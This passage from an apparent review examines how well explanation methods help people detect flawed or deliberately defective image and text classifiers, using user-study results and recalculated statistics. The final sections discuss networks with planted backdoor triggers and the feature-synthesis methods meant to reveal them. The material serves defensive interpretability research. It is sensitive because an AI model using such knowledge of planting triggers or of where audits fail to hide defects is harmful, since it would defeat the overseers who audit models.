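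The same paper also compares explanations from sound and defective models automatically. For attribution maps, the researchers used the Structural Similarity Index, which measures how alike two images look, and defined three measures:

- **Known-signal detection** is the comparison already mentioned, between a defective model's map and an ideal map of the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the maps of a defective and a sound model on an image without the cue. This imitates a user who doesn't know the cue and has no example of it. A high value is bad, because the defective model's maps look normal.
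- **False alarm** compares the maps of a defective and a sound model on an image that does contain the cue. A high value is bad, because the sound model appears to rely on the cue too. A variant compares the sound model's map with the ideal map.

The averages for hand X-rays with a hospital tag were:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
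| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The researchers conclude from the second row that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. But on their own scale, values from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, and only values above 0.75 indicate high similarity. So for Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the defective model's maps looked rather different from the sound model's, even with no tag in the picture. By the measure's definition, that should count in favour of these methods.

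Guided Backprop, a variant of Gradient that passes back only positive signals, is the only method whose value fits the claim. But *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* had already reported that Guided Backprop's maps hardly change when the upper layers of a network are reset to random numbers. Such a method will produce similar maps for many pairs of models, whether or not one of them has a defect.

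Low similarity doesn't prove that a user would notice anything either. Two sound networks trained from different random starts may also produce different maps, so 0.37 is hard to interpret without their similarity as a baseline. A real user usually has only one model and can't compare it with a sound version. Even if she could, the defective model's map might differ without looking wrong. Values near 0.4 therefore neither support nor refute the claim that unknown cues stay hidden. People's ratings are better evidence on this point, despite their weaknesses.

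The false-alarm figures are more damaging to attribution maps. When a sound hand model received a tagged X-ray, its SmoothGrad map had a similarity of 0.53 to the ideal map, compared with 0.66 for the model that relied on the tag. For the dog classifiers, the similarities were almost equal, at 0.73 for the sound model and 0.76 for the defective one. With Gradient, the sound dog model's maps were slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the defective model's (0.71). If the participants saw maps like these, they could learn very little from a highlighted tag about whether the model relied on it. The figures may exaggerate the problem, because the ideal map is blank outside the tag and a mostly dark map may score well without marking the tag strongly.

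Adebayo and colleagues also note that they could show only that the sound models did not rely on the three cues they tested, so a participant who distrusted a sound model may have been right.

The researchers tested whether TCAV's scores differed between the two kinds of model. They found a difference when they included the tag or the stripes as a concept, but not when they included the blur. They also found no significant difference when they included only legitimate concepts, such as the bones of the hand, so a user who never thought of the tag would have seen nothing unusual. TCAV produced no false alarm for the tag.

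Software might suggest concepts that the user hasn't thought of. The researchers tried ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and treats groups of segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The training-example ranking has a different problem. People often judge its quality by the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image, and this share rose in the defective models. One likely reason is that a tagged X-ray brings up other tagged X-rays, all of which came from the pre-puberty class in training. A user who doesn't recognise that the tag links these images could take the ranking as a sign that the model has learned the class well.

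Based on these results, the researchers advise anyone who suspects that a model relies on a visible cue to examine images that contain the cue and request the explanation for the class it favours. The methods can therefore help users check a suspicion, but it remains open how users would come to have one.

### Information that people may not see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown cue even if people don't notice it. To measure this evidence, they replaced the human judge with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether it came from a defective model.

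They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, and planted a small square, a stripe or noise in the images of one class. For each cue, they trained 100 defective and 100 sound models from different random starts. They then trained the judge on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30 of each kind. The score is the judge's accuracy in this test, so 0.5 means it did no better than guessing.

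The idea comes from information theory. For a well-trained judge, the average loss in bits is approximately

$$\text{loss}\approx 1-D_{JS}(P_{\text{sound}},P_{\text{defective}})$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions of explanations are. If sound and defective models produce the same explanations, the divergence is 0 and the loss is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If their explanations never overlap, the loss is 0. The approximation seldom held well in practice, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

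| Planted cue | Attribution maps | Training-example ranking | Concept-based explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, first collection | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Stripe, first collection | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Noise, first collection | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Square, second collection | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Stripe, second collection | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Noise, second collection | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

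The attribution maps came from Integrated Gradients. On the second collection, the judge was right at least 98% of the time even when the image didn't contain the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would have let a person recognise the defect.

Because the judge had to classify unfamiliar models, these results can't come from accidental differences between one pair of networks. At least for these shapes, maps from sound and defective models differ systematically, which the cause-for-concern values had left open. The same maps had cause-for-concern similarities above 0.8, which would count as high and therefore as a bad sign. So the measure can indicate that a defect is invisible even when a trained judge detects it almost every time.

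Cardozo and colleagues used artificial explanations to show another weakness of the three measures. They made ideal maps, which marked the stripe exactly when they should, and maps of pure noise. Known-signal detection was 1.00 for the ideal maps and 0.97 for the noise, and cause-for-concern was 0.99 for the ideal maps and 1.00 for the noise. The judge, by contrast, was right 82% of the time with ideal maps and 51% with noise. The three measures also use a different kind of comparison for each family of explanations, which makes it hard to say whether attribution maps do better than concepts.

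Still, the judge had a large advantage over any person. It studied explanations from 140 models with the correct answer attached, and all the defective ones relied on the cue that it later had to detect. The cue was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the judge. A participant in the dog experiment saw a few explanations and never learned whether an answer was right. The paper also doesn't compare the judge with human participants, so its claim that people miss the information rests on the researchers' own impression of the maps. Its scores show that an explanation method isn't necessarily to blame when people fail, but not that people could learn to do better, and an explanation that only another classifier can read hasn't helped anyone understand the model.

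### Comparing two models

A rating depends partly on how strict a person is, which may be why the warning lowered the scores of sound models too. Asking people which of two models is more biased avoids this, because a strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on the order.

Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2024) used comparisons of this kind in *NOMATTERXAI* for text classifiers, such as detectors of hate speech. Their explanations are "alterfactual" examples, which, unlike counterfactuals, change the input as much as possible while the prediction stays the same. If a classifier gives the same answer after "Republicans" becomes "Democrats", the political group didn't matter to that prediction.

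Their program produces such an example in several steps:

1. It removes each word of the text in turn and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls.
2. It goes through the words from the least to the most important, up to a fixed number.
3. It looks for an opposite of each word that belongs to the same category, using either ConceptNet (a database of relations between words) or ChatGPT.
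4. It keeps the replacement if the predicted class stays the same, the probability moves by no more than 0.05, and the new text remains similar enough to the original.

Nguyen and colleagues report that these examples helped people compare the biases of different classifiers accurately. This is a useful addition to the dog experiments because participants had to distinguish between models rather than approve or reject one. But comparing biases is a narrower achievement than finding an unknown defect. The word pairs draw attention to attributes such as gender or politics, so people don't have to think of these possible biases on their own.

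The method also tends to reassure people about the classifier, because it begins with the words that matter least and discards every replacement that changes the prediction. If a classifier relies heavily on gender, the program will often fail to produce an example that swaps "he" for "she", and that failure is evidence of bias. People would therefore have to see the program's failures as well as its successes. A small but consistent bias could also stay below the limit of 0.05 in every text.

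### Judging a patient's case instead of the model

Doctors who use a classifier usually decide about one patient at a time, and experiments in medicine often measure those decisions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The map always came last, so, as in the husky and wolf experiment, some of that small gain may come from looking again.

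As in the dog experiments, the predictions had most of the effect. But surgeons' accuracy on patients doesn't show whether they can detect a defective model, because a surgeon who follows a good model without looking at the map will also do well. To test whether the maps protect patients from a bad model, experimenters have to include one and check whether surgeons follow it less often when they see the maps.

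The same problem affects ratings of trust. The review describes another experiment, with 118 participants who were not medical experts, as the most rigorous it found. In that experiment, counterfactual images produced more trust, satisfaction and understanding than LIME or another attribution method. More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy, and a single measurement of trust can't show whether people would stop trusting a defective model.

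*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which physicians received recommendations from an AI that were sometimes unsafe. They examined six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. The experimenters relied on medical judgement to classify the recommendations as safe or unsafe, and doctors in a pilot agreed with the classification 93% of the time. This makes the task realistic, but a physician can refuse an unsafe dose because she knows the right treatment, just as the dog testers rejected a model that called a beagle a pug. She doesn't have to know what is wrong with the AI, or whether its next recommendation will be unsafe too.

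### Approving a model despite its bias

Whether people think a model should be used depends on how they believe it works and whether they find that acceptable. In pilots for the Two4Two experiment, Sixt and colleagues found that people approved models they knew to be biased. This contradicts experimenters' usual assumption that anyone who finds a planted defect will reject the model.

A participant may notice that a model uses an animal's colour and still reasonably recommend it, because its predictions are mostly right or because colour does go with the class in the images she has seen. Nobody has told her where the model will be used or how serious a mistake would be. Under the answer key, her recommendation would count as missing the defect, even though she could have described it correctly.

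Written reasons can separate these cases, and participants in both dog experiments were asked for reasons. In the 2020 study, most reasons came from the prepared list, which let participants say that the map highlighted an unexpected part of the image without saying which part. The 2022 study gives ratings but no count of how many people named the cue. A 3 in its table could come from someone who found the cue and thought it tolerable, or from someone who found nothing and chose the middle of the scale. In their main experiment, Sixt and colleagues dropped the question of approval and asked people which attributes the model used.

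## Asking people which features the model relies on

Experimenters name some features and ask people whether the model uses each one, or how much it matters to the model. If they have measured how much the model relies on a feature, such as an animal's colour, they can mark the answers right or wrong. Whether someone would recommend the model is harder to mark, because it depends partly on what that person is willing to tolerate.

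### Picture or caption

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, reports an early version of this test with two features. The researchers wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them. For one network, every caption named the right class, so the word alone was enough to classify the photograph. For the others, random words replaced some or all of the captions. The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on the caption would do badly.

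Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged the networks at the two extremes, one trained with only correct captions and the other with only random captions. Each worker judged one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, workers looked at four images with their attribution maps and rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption each were to the model. Workers also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

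People gave the higher rating to the feature that mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 300 judgements (fifty workers with six tasks each), guessing would score at least 52% about a quarter of the time. If the researchers counted ties as wrong, guessing would score somewhat below 50%, because workers could also rate both features equally. For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture, but people thought that the network with correct captions relied more on the caption. Whenever one attribution method led people to the right feature, the other didn't. People were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

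Kim and colleagues contrast this with TCAV, whose scores closely matched the test on photographs without captions. But they made this comparison themselves and never showed the scores to participants. So the experiment is evidence that people misread attribution maps, but it did not test whether they would read TCAV's scores correctly. It also had no group that saw the photographs and predictions without maps.

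### Plain examples as the competitor

People can learn a lot about a model by looking at its outputs. Sixt and colleagues mention Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which favoured white people over people of colour. Users discovered this from the cropped pictures, without any explanation method. An explanation method should therefore help people find more defects than they would from the outputs alone, or find them more reliably.

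In 2021, Schuessler and colleagues tested how well people could identify the features a network relies on from example images alone. They recruited 30 people with academic degrees through Prolific, an online pool of research participants, and showed them a grid of 150 images of the two abstract animals, Peekies and Stretchies. The grid's five columns ran from animals that the network confidently classified as Stretchies to those it confidently classified as Peekies. The data contained two biases, in the animals' colour and rotation. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how plausible it was that the network used each of several patterns.

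Most participants (83%) recognised that the network used the position of the limbs, which defines the two animals. Only 43% found the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. Participants didn't agree with every suggestion, since 90% and 83% correctly rejected the two irrelevant patterns. The researchers wanted the biases to be hard to find, because an explanation method can't improve on plain examples if everyone already finds the bias. The 2021 paper doesn't measure how strongly the network relied on colour or rotation, so some participants who denied these biases may have been partly right.

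### The experiment with 240 people

Sixt and colleagues closed this gap in 2022 by measuring each attribute's effect on the network. In their answer key, legs, colour and shape are relevant, and background and posture are irrelevant. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses, statistical tests and rules for excluding participants before collecting any data. This prevents researchers from picking the most flattering analysis afterwards.

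Participants first watched three videos, each under four minutes long, about the animals, machine learning and the display they would use. Anyone who failed a comprehension test twice had to leave. Those who stayed saw the display, marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system, and wrote a short justification. Each correct answer earned an extra £0.40.

In the first study, 50 people saw only plain examples. These were cut to ten rows of five images because earlier pilots had shown that people's attention was limited. The columns were labelled from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other. Of the 43 people left after exclusions, 86% marked the legs as relevant but only 49% marked the colour, a significant difference. Shape was marked by 74%, which was not significantly lower than the figure for legs.

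The second study randomly assigned 240 people to one of three displays. Each display had 50 images, which were inputs to the same network or altered versions of those inputs.

- **Plain examples.** This was the grid from the first study.
- **Counterfactual images.** Each row showed one animal in five versions, altered so that the network's output matched the label of each column.
- **Concepts.** Each row showed five images in which software had highlighted the regions belonging to one concept. The software had found the concepts by itself.

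The counterfactuals were possible because the network was invertible: its calculation can run backwards, from internal features to an image. The network turns an image $x$ into a list of features $z=\varphi(x)$ and calculates its output as $f(x)=w^\top z+b$, where $w$ holds the weight of each feature. To change the output, the researchers added a multiple of $w$ to the features and ran the network backwards:

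$$\tilde{x}=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w),\qquad f(\tilde{x})=f(x)+\alpha\,w^\top w$$

If $w^\top w$ were 2 and the output had to rise from −3 to 1, $\alpha$ would be 2. The altered image then has exactly the output required for its column. The formula does not guarantee that only relevant attributes change, and this later caused problems.

To find the concepts, the software split the activations of a middle layer into ten recurring components, and the researchers kept the five that correlated most with the network's output. These correlations were only between 0.21 and 0.34, so each concept accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the output. The rows in the concept display weren't sorted by the output because the correlations were too weak. Participants who saw this display therefore had less information about the network's decisions than those who saw plain examples.

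The researchers expected counterfactuals to do better than plain examples, and concepts to do worse. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | Counterfactuals | Plain examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |
| Legs (relevant) | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Shape (relevant) | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
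| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |

Concepts did significantly worse than plain examples, with an overall accuracy of 31.7% according to the paper's text. The overall difference between counterfactuals and plain examples was about a fifth of a question per person, which was not significant.

Counterfactuals were significantly better for legs and colour and significantly worse for the background, with no significant difference for shape or posture. The researchers hadn't preregistered these comparisons by attribute, but they corrected them for the number of tests.

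### How steady the comparison is

Participants who saw the plain-examples display had an overall accuracy of 73.4% in the first study and 80.8% in the second. For shape, their accuracy was 74.4% and 93.0%, respectively. The overall difference between these two groups, which saw the same display, was twice the 3.7-point gap between the counterfactual and plain-examples groups. This doesn't cast doubt on the random assignment in the second study, but it suggests that the 3.7-point gap could easily change direction if the study were repeated.

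Exclusions also make the comparison less certain. The software rejected 145 people during the second study, and the researchers replaced them. After data collection, two annotators read the written answers and removed another 48 people who had copied and pasted answers or badly misunderstood the task. They removed 9 of the 80 people who saw plain examples, 18 who saw counterfactuals and 21 who saw concepts. The preregistration allowed this, but a confusing display may have caused some of the misunderstanding. If so, removing the confused people made the counterfactuals look better than they would be for ordinary users.

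Some of the five attributes are also more informative about defects than others. Participants knew from the tutorial that the legs distinguish the two animals, and they could notice the link between shape and class without learning anything about the network. Colour is the best test of whether people found something unexpected, and counterfactuals had a large advantage on it, with 51 of 62 people against 42 of 71.

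### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A person can find more of the relevant features just by calling more features relevant. Three of the five features were relevant, so someone who marked all of them as relevant would be right 60% of the time without looking at the display. To detect this, one has to count hits (relevant features called relevant) separately from false alarms (irrelevant features called relevant).

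Sixt and colleagues don't report hit rates or false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate both from the table, using the researchers' answer key. For counterfactuals, the average hit rate is (100.0 + 82.3 + 90.3) / 3 = 90.9%. People wrongly called the background relevant in 21.0% of cases and posture in 29.0%, for an average false-alarm rate of 25.0%.

A single number, the sensitivity index $d'$, combines the two rates. Suppose that each attribute gives a participant some impression of how much it matters, and that she answers "relevant" when this impression is above her personal threshold $c$. The impressions vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of $\mu_1$ for relevant attributes and $\mu_0$ for irrelevant ones. If $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$, the hit rate is $H=\Phi(\mu_1-c)$ and the false-alarm rate is $F=\Phi(\mu_0-c)$.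 Reversing $\Phi$ and subtracting removes the threshold:

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

Under these assumptions, a strict and a lenient participant who distinguish relevant from irrelevant features equally well get the same $d'$. A value of 0 means that participants call irrelevant features relevant as often as they do relevant ones. A negative value means that they call irrelevant features relevant more often, so reversing all their answers would improve their performance.

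| Recalculated from the 2022 results | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 90.9% | 25.0% | 2.01 |
| Plain examples | 79.4% | 16.9% | 1.78 |
| Concepts | 36.7% | 74.6% | −1.00 |

People shown counterfactuals had more hits but also more false alarms. They answered "relevant" to 65% of all questions, compared with 54% for people shown plain examples, so they probably got some of their extra hits by answering "relevant" more readily.

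The remaining advantage in $d'$ depends on which attributes are included. Without shape, the gap widens to 2.02 against 1.56. But if one compares only colour with background, plain examples score higher, at 1.96 against 1.73. These figures also pool people and attributes, because five answers per person are too few to calculate a separate $d'$ for each. They describe the results but can't be used to test which display is better.

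### What the written justifications explain

Many participants, whichever display they saw, thought that a relevant feature had to hold in every image. One person who saw plain examples noticed blue animals of both kinds and wrote, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Those who thought in terms of likelihood did better. One of them wrote that Peekies were more likely to be blue but that this was "not always true".

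The strict rule fails for most irrelevant cues, even though it sounds sensible. For example, the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", although most posts didn't contain it. A person who expected to find the word in every post about atheism would have dismissed it. The tutorial might have prevented some of these mistakes by explaining that a cue can influence a decision without determining it.

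The false alarms about the background have a different cause. Of the people with counterfactuals, 29 wrote that they saw no change in the background and therefore considered it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change. Nine of them thought it too slight to matter, but 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Thirteen people in this group got the background wrong, so this inference accounts for almost all of those errors.

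The change participants saw in the background's colour was real but small. The researchers trained a second network to measure image attributes and applied it to the counterfactuals. On average, the background's colour varied by 0.045 along a row, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour, 0.624 for shape and 0.662 for the legs. Printing these numbers next to each row might have prevented the false alarms, but it would also have left participants with much less to work out themselves.

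People with the concept display struggled to tell apart features that occupy the same place. One participant wrote that a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or rotation mattered. Another expected a display about the legs to mark only the legs and the neighbouring blocks, but found that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Across all displays, 38 people expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently.

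This explains why people with concepts missed relevant attributes, but not why 81% of them called the background relevant. The highlighted regions came from a coarse grid of eight by eight cells, so they may have spilled over the animal's edges. People also rarely do so much worse than guessing on both relevant and irrelevant attributes. If this group's answers were accidentally recorded in reverse, the true accuracy would be 67.8%. Nothing in the paper points to such a mistake, and the quoted misunderstandings seem genuine, but the raw answers should be checked before anyone treats a $d'$ of −1 as typical of concepts. These concepts were also so weakly related to the output that a poor result is little evidence about concept-based explanations in general.

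### Showing what a highlighted region means

Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, tried to solve the problem of overlapping features by combining a map with examples. Their method, CRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer:

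$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to $j$. If $i$ supplied a quarter of the sum, it receives a quarter of $j$'s relevance. CRP does the same calculation but follows only the relevance that passes through a chosen channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image), which gives a separate map for each channel. The researchers add the images for which that channel contributed most to a prediction, so that people can work out what it detects. These images can help distinguish two channels that mark the same part of an animal, since one might come with pictures of blue things and the other with pictures of round ones.

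For their experiment, they trained two networks, only one of which relied on a thick black border around the image. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw explanations for images with the border and said whether the border had influenced the prediction. There were five explanation methods, with 25 people for each. The rates below are from the paper, where the false alarm rate is 1 minus the reported true negative rate. The values of $d'$ are again recalculated.

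| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 27.4% | 1.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 47.4% | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 50.3% | 0.09 |

People who saw Integrated Gradients maps could hardly tell the two networks apart, which agrees with the caption experiment. They still reported the highest confidence of any group, about 77%. CRP worked best, although people found it the least clear and found the maps from Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation the clearest. Asking users how clear each method was would therefore have been a poor way to choose one.

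With Grad-CAM, people had a hit rate of 75%, but they also blamed the border in 47% of the cases where it had no influence. For all five methods, people were better at recognising the border's influence than at ruling it out. The question may have contributed to this by naming the border, which gave people a reason to suspect it.

This is the most favourable result for an explanation method among the experiments with named features. But nobody saw plain examples, so the result doesn't show that CRP is better than looking at the two networks' predictions. Also, according to the paper, the researchers chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would become significant. If they looked at results before choosing that number, the reported significance overstates the evidence.

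### When people see the reliance but don't object

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) studied explanations that consist only of example images. They simulated an AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain a decision, they showed other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. These images all shared the features the AI used, while other features varied at random. For example, if the decision about an image of a man close to the tracks was explained with pictures of other people close to the tracks, in all kinds of scenery, the AI was using distance and ignoring the background.

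Participants rated the AI higher when the images kept a relevant feature (the person's distance from the tracks, direction or action). They generally didn't mind when the images also kept the same background, which is irrelevant to the danger, and sometimes even preferred it. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may not recognise when an AI relies on irrelevant features.

But a participant may instead have given her ratings because she noticed that the background was always the same and saw no harm in it, or because she found the more similar images a better match. Asking her directly whether the AI used the background would have distinguished these possibilities. The same problem arose with people who approved a model they knew to be biased.

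### Naming the feature and predicting the output

Experimenters can infer what people have understood from how well they predict or influence the output, instead of asking them which features matter. Several results suggest that the two measures can differ.

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) presents a game in which players feed a pack of aliens any combination of five plants, and a model determines how fast the pack grows. After every second round, players see their last two choices, and some also see counterfactuals, which are changes to those choices that would have led to a better result. After twelve rounds, players say which plants mattered and which did not. As with the abstract animals, they have no prior knowledge to draw on.

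*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) used the game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. One kind showed the smallest change that would have helped, and the other showed a small change that also had to be plausible. Players who saw the smallest changes did better in the game, but they were no better at stating which plants were relevant. They may have remembered combinations that worked without working out which plants made a difference.

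The opposite can happen too. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with attribution maps, summarises a 2020 experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which maps helped people understand which features an image network used, but not how those features affected its predictions. Predicting an output requires knowing the direction and strength of each feature's effect, which a list of relevant features doesn't include.

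In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify time series, such as measurements plotted over time. The researchers constructed explanations that resembled attribution maps and varied how correct they were. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well, but even with fully correct ones, only some participants were well above chance. Some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. This last finding is exploratory and needs confirmation, but the abstract animals illustrate how it could arise. Clear Stretchies mostly have round blocks, so a person who believes that the network relies mainly on the blocks would predict most of these cases correctly and go wrong only on Stretchies with cubic blocks.

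## Asking people to recognise a planted trigger

In the experiments with named features, participants looked at images that contained the feature. Someone who receives a finished network may not have such images. Suppose a network outputs "albatross" whenever a picture contains a clownfish patch, but none of the available photographs contains one. The network's predictions on those photographs will look normal, and attribution maps can't mark a patch that isn't there. A training-example ranking might bring up the altered training images, but the recipient usually doesn't have them. As with the hospital tag, TCAV helps only if the user already suspects the trigger.

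Casper and colleagues planted their 12 triggers to create this situation. Feature synthesis can still work here because it generates its own images. It searches for an image that the network would classify as an albatross, and if the result resembles a clownfish, a person may recognise the clownfish.

### Attribution maps with the trigger in the picture

Before testing feature synthesis, Casper and colleagues pasted the four patch triggers into photographs and checked whether attribution maps marked the patch. Having photographs that contain the trigger is an advantage a real user would lack. They tested 16 attribution methods on ResNet50 and on VGG19, another image network with the same patch triggers planted.

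The answer key for each photograph was a mask with the value 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere. The score was the correlation between the map and the mask:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the values of the map and the mask at pixel $i$, and the bars denote averages over the picture. For comparison, the researchers scored a simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network.

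Over 100 photographs, most of the methods had difficulty beating the edge detector. Five, including LIME, did somewhat better than it on average. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the picture after another and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. Occlusion may suit these patches especially well, since the researchers note that it works poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

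The score heavily penalises maps that mark only part of the patch. In the training images, a patch covered 64 × 64 of the 224 × 224 pixels, or about 8%. A map that marked a tenth of those patch pixels and nothing else would have a correlation of only about 0.3, although it would direct a person to the right place. Nobody showed these maps to people, so the result doesn't establish that users would have missed the patch. The comparison with the edge detector is still worrying, because an edge detector would produce the same map for a network without a trigger.

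### How a computer makes candidate images

Training a network means adjusting its numbers while the images stay fixed. Feature synthesis does the reverse. In the simplest version, the computer starts from random pixels, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the score of the chosen class, makes those changes and repeats:

$$x_{s+1}=x_s+\eta\,\nabla_x\bigl[f_t(x_s)-\lambda R(x_s)\bigr]$$

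Here $x_s$ is the image after $s$ steps, $f_t$ is the network's score for the class $t$, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. $R$ is a penalty for undesirable images, such as very noisy ones, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without restrictions, the search tends to end in patterns that people see as noise but the network assigns to the chosen class. The methods therefore differ mainly in how they restrict the image.

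Casper and colleagues tested seven existing versions and two new ones:

- **TABOR** searches for a small pattern that causes the wrong answer, with penalties on its size. Its developers had recovered triggers of a few pixels with it, but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones.
- **Feature visualisation** makes an image that strongly activates one neuron. There were four versions. The image was either a sum of waves (Fourier) or the output of a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position (CPPN). The neuron was either the output neuron for the class or one of ten inner neurons that influence it.
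- **Adversarial patch** optimises a patch so that it causes the wrong answer wherever the computer pastes it, in many different photographs.
- **RFLA-Perturb** (from "robust feature-level adversaries") does the same, but an image generator draws the patch. The search adjusts the generator's internal values instead of individual pixels, so the patch tends to contain object-like shapes.
- **RFLA-Gen**, one of the new methods, retrains the generator itself, which can then produce many different patches.
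- **SNAFUE**, the other new method, starts with RFLA patches and looks through 265,457 pieces of real images for those that the network represents most similarly. It keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the wrong answer.

The patch methods need photographs to paste patches into, but the photographs don't have to contain the trigger. SNAFUE can find only what is in its collection. Even when the researchers added the four real patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE's ten results included the right one in only two cases.

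### What a thousand people recognised

For each trigger and method, participants saw ten synthesised images and answered the question "Which of the 8 images below do they remind you of?" For the natural objects, the eight options were words instead of images. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. Each of the nine methods had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine together.

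The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The averages for each type of trigger are calculated from the paper's results for the individual triggers.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, output neuron | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
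| CPPN, output neuron | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best single method was RFLA-Perturb, at 47%. Later accounts attribute 49% to the "best method", but *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* makes clear that this was the result for all nine methods together. The difference between the two results isn't statistically significant.

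The average recognition rate was 47%, but most individual rates were close to 0% or 100%. With RFLA-Perturb, 99% of people recognised the sandwich and 98% the fork, but only 10% the strawberry and 1% the jaguar style. With RFLA-Gen, 96% recognised the apple and 1% the fork. Because the rates varied so much and there were only 12 triggers, the ranking of the best methods is uncertain. RFLA-Perturb beat RFLA-Gen by about 6 percentage points, but treating the triggers as a sample of possible triggers gives that difference a standard error of about 13 points, which surveying more people wouldn't reduce much.

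Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods together, because nobody can predict which one will work for a given trigger. Their results support this only in part. For each of the 12 triggers, at least one method did better alone than all nine did together. For example, 86% of people recognised the donut from RFLA-Gen's images, but only 45% did from the combined display. Apparently, the misleading images distracted people from the helpful ones. Combining methods would work better if users could tell which images were helpful.

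The strength of a trigger didn't predict whether people recognised it. Natural objects affected the network least but were the easiest to recognise with the best methods. Styles had a strong effect, but with most methods people recognised them at a rate close to chance. An image generator or a collection of photographs can show a whole fork, but a texture such as elephant skin has no outline to recognise. Results for inner neurons were poor partly because the software sometimes failed and produced only a grey square.

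### What the eight options do to the score

In several cases, none of the 100 people chose the right answer. If they had guessed at random, the probability of this would have been less than one in 500,000. They must have agreed on a wrong option that looked more like the synthesised images.

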